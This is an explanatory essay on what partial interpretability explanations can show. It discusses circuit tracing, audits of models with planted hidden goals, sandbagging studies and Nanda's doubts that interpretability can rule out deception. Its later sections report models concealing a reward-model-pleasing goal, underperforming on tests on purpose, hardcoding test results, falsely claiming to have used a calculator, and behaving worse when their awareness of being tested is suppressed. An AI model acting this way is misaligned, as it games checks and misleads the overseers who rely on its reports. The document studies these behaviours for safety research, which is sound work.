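| Several components have known roles | What each part does | How the parts depend on one another |
| An account fits one network | A candidate mechanism there | What stays the same in other networks |

They also want researchers to consider how far a finding depends on the method of measurement, and whether the unit studied, such as a neuron or a circuit, is the right one.

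In one example, from mice, neurons on both sides of a motor area become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggested that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. An interpreter who removed only one of two such components in a neural network might conclude that it was unimportant.

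This approach helps a reader see which experiment is missing, but it doesn't measure how much is missing. Hu and colleagues expect a single study to address only some of the questions, and don't want people to use the principles as "a static checklist". A researcher could answer each question carefully and still not know that a particular attention head belonged in the circuit.

### Fact sheets for methods

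An older paper, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), proposes publishing a standard description of each explanation method. The template has 36 items in five groups: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Whoever fills it in states whether the method explains one prediction, a group of cases or a whole model, lists its caveats, intended uses and sources of uncertainty, and warns users if its explanations are not causal. Sokol and Flach completed a sheet for LIME as an example.

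They recommend giving each sheet a version number, so users know when it changes. Authors should also say whether they are describing an algorithm or a particular piece of software, because software can lack a property that the theory guarantees.

A fact sheet covers omissions that every explanation from a method shares. A sheet for circuit tracing could include a warning that all the graphs take attention patterns as given. This omission hardly matters for one prompt but hides the main step on the Aunt Sally prompt, and a sheet for the whole method couldn't show that difference. Sokol and Flach include an item for how well an explanation holds beyond the case that produced it, but the answer differs from one explanation to the next. Authors could still save work by describing the shared omissions once in the sheet and using the record for each explanation to cover the rest.

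### Keeping the gap visible

Error nodes record an omission inside the explanation itself. Lindsey and colleagues include them to show more precisely how incomplete a graph is. In one failed case that Ameisen and colleagues published, Haiku refuses a scrambled-letter request for a malicious office macro. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a reader can see that the graph can't explain where the refusal came from.

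A wrong label, however, doesn't produce an error node. When the researchers studied addition, they found a feature that was active when adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but examples of text had led them to think it was active for any sum ending in 5. They could catch such mistakes by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where no such plot exists.

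Readers can also learn from published failures where a method fails, which they can't learn from successful examples. But the published failures are selected too, probably in favour of ones the researchers understood well enough to describe. Reporting a success rate also helps, even one as rough as Lindsey and colleagues' one in four.

### A record for the Dallas trace

The table below is a short record for the explanation of why Haiku answers "Austin". Its entries come from the two circuit-tracing papers, and the last column lists what their text omits.

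| Field | Entry | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Why the model's answer is "Austin" | An explicit contrast, such as "rather than Sacramento" |
| Inputs | One prompt, with variants for the swap tests | The range of prompts that the account covers |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024 | – |
| Method | Attribution graph from a 30-million-feature transcoder, features grouped by hand, tests by suppression and swapping | A comparison with a randomised network |
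| Frozen or excluded parts | Frozen: attention patterns and rescaling factors. Excluded: inactive features, pruned nodes and "boring" features | – |
| Share unexplained | Average reconstruction error of 21.7% for the transcoder | The share for this graph and for the final diagram |
| Alternatives not ruled out | A direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the route through Texas | How much each route contributes |
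| Purpose | To show that the model can take an intermediate step internally | – |
| Unsupported uses | Estimating how often the model reasons this way; showing that it has no dangerous mechanisms | – |

The most important missing figure is the share of the answer "Austin" that the diagram leaves unexplained. The 21.7% doesn't measure this, because it is an average over many texts and layers. The authors left out "boring" features deliberately, which is a good reason not to treat a low score for the diagram as a failure, but they could still publish the score with that explanation. They could also use the influence matrix to estimate how much of the answer came through Texas and how much came directly from "Dallas".

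The papers do include much of the rest, including the warning about dangerous mechanisms. They also report that the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, and so could not adjust the groups to suit the results. But this information is spread over two very long papers, and someone who sees only the diagram will miss it.

### Will anyone read it?

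A record can be too long to be useful. If every explanation came with answers to 36 items, readers might skip them all, including the one that mattered. Lin and Liu consider the related objection that authors will fill an assumptions section with stock phrases, and they want reviewers to check that the assumptions have substance. Their audits measured what authors disclose but did not test whether readers notice it.

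In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They favour minimal guidelines that authors can justify and revise. One precedent is MIAME, a 2001 biology standard that lists the minimum information others need to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

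The placement of caveats may matter as much as their number. A caption for the Dallas trace could read "one of at least two routes; attention not explained", with the other fields on a linked page. Lin and Liu's first requirement works in a similar way, since more people read an abstract than a limitations section.

### Omissions that nobody has noticed

Authors can't list a missing component they don't know about. They can report how much their account leaves unexplained, the inputs on which it fails and the tests they didn't run, but other people may have to find the component. When Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit in 2022, they could not have recorded the further backup heads that Gong and colleagues found four years later.

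Lan and colleagues therefore propose a public platform where people can add to the record after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. On the platform, researchers could attach failed replications, negative results and small corrections to the claims they affect. The platform would also track which assumptions each claim depends on, and alert people who follow a claim if someone shows that one of its assumptions is false.

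The platform doesn't yet have a community of users. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking small parts of other people's papers takes time and brings little prestige, but they hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions will help. These incentives wouldn't give reviewers access to the model, though. Anyone can explore the published graph for the Dallas prompt, but running a new ablation to look for omissions requires access to Haiku's internal activations.

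## What can be concluded from a partial explanation?

The Dallas trace is good evidence that Haiku sometimes takes an intermediate step before it answers, but it gives almost no reason to think Haiku lacks dangerous mechanisms, because one could be in any part the trace leaves out.

### Finding a mechanism and finding none

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku problems that involved cos(23423), which it cannot calculate. In one version, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. Suppressing the features involved moved the reported cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to match.

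In another version, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The attribution graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't rule out a calculation their method had missed. For example, Haiku might have favoured numbers near 1 or −1, where the cosines of random angles cluster.

The account of Haiku working backwards is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, but Haiku may still have worked backwards. The claim that Haiku did no calculation, however, covers the whole network, so a single calculation anywhere would make it false.

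A mechanism that researchers think they have found may not be real, because they may have mislabelled a feature or activated a normally dormant pathway. But they know where to test further, which they wouldn't if they had found nothing.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and a method detects a quarter of those goals and never raises a false alarm. It flags 25 models and clears 975, of which 75 have a hidden goal. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model has a hidden goal from 10% to 75/975, or 7.7%. If the method detected 95% of hidden goals, only 5 of the 905 cleared models would have one, or about 0.6%.

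In general, if *p* is the probability before the test and *d* is the share of hidden goals that the method catches:

probability after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The table adds a version in which the method also flags 5% of the models without a hidden goal.

| Hidden goals caught | False alarms | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 7.7% | 100% |
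| 95% | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 5% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

If the weaker method also gives a few false alarms, an alarm is more likely to be false than true. An alarm still raises the probability from 10% to 36%, while a clean result barely changes it.

All these rates are invented, and the hard part is finding the real ones. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them useful insight on about a quarter of prompts, but it would be a mistake to use that share as the detection rate. A hidden goal might affect many prompts, giving researchers many chances to notice it, or only prompts that nobody tries.

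A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lindsey and colleagues considered what their method could contribute to a safety case. They judged that failing to find a problem would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance that they had just missed it. The guarantees about discarded details that Greenspan and colleagues hope to obtain would make such a result stronger evidence that a model is safe.

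### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers need models whose hidden goals they already know to measure a detection rate. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on fictional research about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The supposed biases included preferences for chocolate in recipes and for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself.

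They then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders helped, because some of the active features pointed to the goal. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal what the model has learned to hide when answering.

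Because all four teams studied the same model, their three successes don't give a detection rate for hidden goals in general. They also don't give one for sparse autoencoders, which were only one of several techniques. The exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did include harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where auditors looked for models that underperformed on tests. In the first phase, the auditors missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

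### Larger tests

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, and the agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. Because the agent always had to make ten guesses, it could never declare a model free of planted behaviours, and the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

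With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58% without looking inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they helped in some cases. For example, one model was sceptical about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat and in 8 of 16 using an autoencoder, which brought up features for AI governance and criticism of government. With a prompting tool, it discovered this in 15 of 16.

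Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the auditing agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An auditor can therefore report nothing even when it has the relevant evidence.

Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

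Some of that difference might arise because certain models show their behaviour more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to control for this. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every training method. Four interpretability techniques still gave very different results depending on the method. Quirks were often harder to find when they were blended into a normal stage of training than when they were added afterwards, and generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

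An interpretability tool can also look better than it is if prompting alone would have revealed the answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models explained their rule honestly, some gave a false rule, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

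When the model's explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as looking inside it. When they were false or absent, methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The researchers' analysis suggests that most of the unsuccessful methods mainly picked up what information the input contained rather than which parts of it the decision depended on.

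### From planted goals to real ones

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they know what an auditing method should find, so they can tell when it has failed. It is less clear what the success rates imply about goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues give a reason theirs might be harder to find, which is that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without writing out a plan that an auditor could read.

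Making planted models more realistic might help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of realism and reports that they correlate with how well audits go. But it doesn't establish that realism affects how well audits go, and someone could train a model to score well on the measures without making it more realistic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. For now, there is no measured detection rate for natural hidden goals to use in the formula above.

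### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Amodei hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers can currently find a jailbreak only by trying it. People often make a similar argument about deception, saying that a clever enough AI could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder.

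Neel Nanda once accepted this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that people who make it hold behavioural tests to a high standard but assume that interpretability has no equally deep problems. Researchers would have to prove a negative with tools that always leave some error, and it is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He doubts that either approach can make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable (perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe). He is less sure what will happen if large numbers of AI systems take over the research, since they could inspect every feature in a dictionary.

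Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose ten methods each catch a quarter of hidden goals and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten miss a goal is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so ten clean results would lower the probability of a hidden goal from the original 10% to about 0.6%. A clean result from one method that catches 95% of hidden goals would lower it about as much. But if all ten methods miss the same goals, the probability stays at 7.7% no matter how many of them the auditor runs.

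Independence therefore matters as much as the number of methods, and it is hard to check. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this problem about one of Anthropic's safety assessments. Most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

A reader of Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuits. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and discard the rest without searching it. Any deceptive circuit in the discarded part would be removed too.

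Other readers doubted that researchers could get that far. One estimated that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of a model and account for at most 20% to 50% of those parts. Another pointed out that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information missing from its labels, and that many parts that make sense separately may do something unexpected together. Discarding the remainder also reduces performance. Without its error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts.

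Another reader defended internal evidence by questioning the benchmarks. Companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into planted models. Prompting may therefore reveal less about commercial models than it does in experiments, which would make looking inside the models more useful by comparison.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* takes a harsher view than Nanda does. It argues that other methods can probably achieve the goals of interpretability better, especially countering deception. The results in *AuditBench* partly support this. But in *Pando*, looking inside the models helped when their own explanations were missing or false, which is the situation people worry about with deception.

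### From an explanation to an intervention

Researchers can sometimes change a behaviour without fully explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model that Marks and colleagues had trained, this time knowing its goal. They found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active on all 100 of their prompts in chat format, but on only one of them without it. Suppressing this feature and related ones lowered the probability of a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%.

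The chocolate bias had a more complicated cause. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and other routes that didn't depend on them contributed more. Yet setting the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables".

Suppose, for example, that "chocolate" gets a score of 6 from the other routes and 2 from the bias features, while "vegetables" gets 5. Setting the bias features to zero leaves "chocolate" ahead by 6 to 5. Reversing them changes their contribution to −2, and "vegetables" wins by 5 to 4. The reversal works because it overcomes the lead that the other routes give "chocolate", so it can succeed even if nobody has identified those routes. For the same reason, its success doesn't show that the bias features were the main cause of the original answer.

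Knowing where a mechanism is may also be little help in changing it. Hase and colleagues studied this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts stored in language models. Causal tracing locates a fact by scrambling the model's representation of its subject, such as a city, and then restoring the activations at one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit.

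This is possible because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If an early layer adds "Paris", an edit to a later layer can cancel it and add "Rome", even though the later layer never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues later offered a related explanation, that an edit can work through a normally dormant pathway.

Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every one of their underperforming models by training on a single correct demonstration of a test, without locating any mechanism. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement wasn't reliable evidence that a model had been holding back.

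### Internal evidence in a system card

AI companies publish system cards that describe a model's abilities and the safety tests it has undergone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes an experiment like the earlier one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated their behavioural tests.

Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. It offers two readings. The model may be more willing to take part in misuse in real situations than the ordinary tests suggest. Or asking itself whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real situations, and the suppression removed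 a useful safeguard.

The experiment shows that the representations affect behaviour, but both readings predict that result. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very difficult to test which reading is right. He also notes that the intervention made the model mention less often that it was being tested, but may have had little effect on awareness it didn't express. If so, the modest increase could understate how much the model's behaviour depends on believing it is being tested.

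Anthropic later became less confident about its models' alignment in general. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It said it raised the estimate because it was less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.
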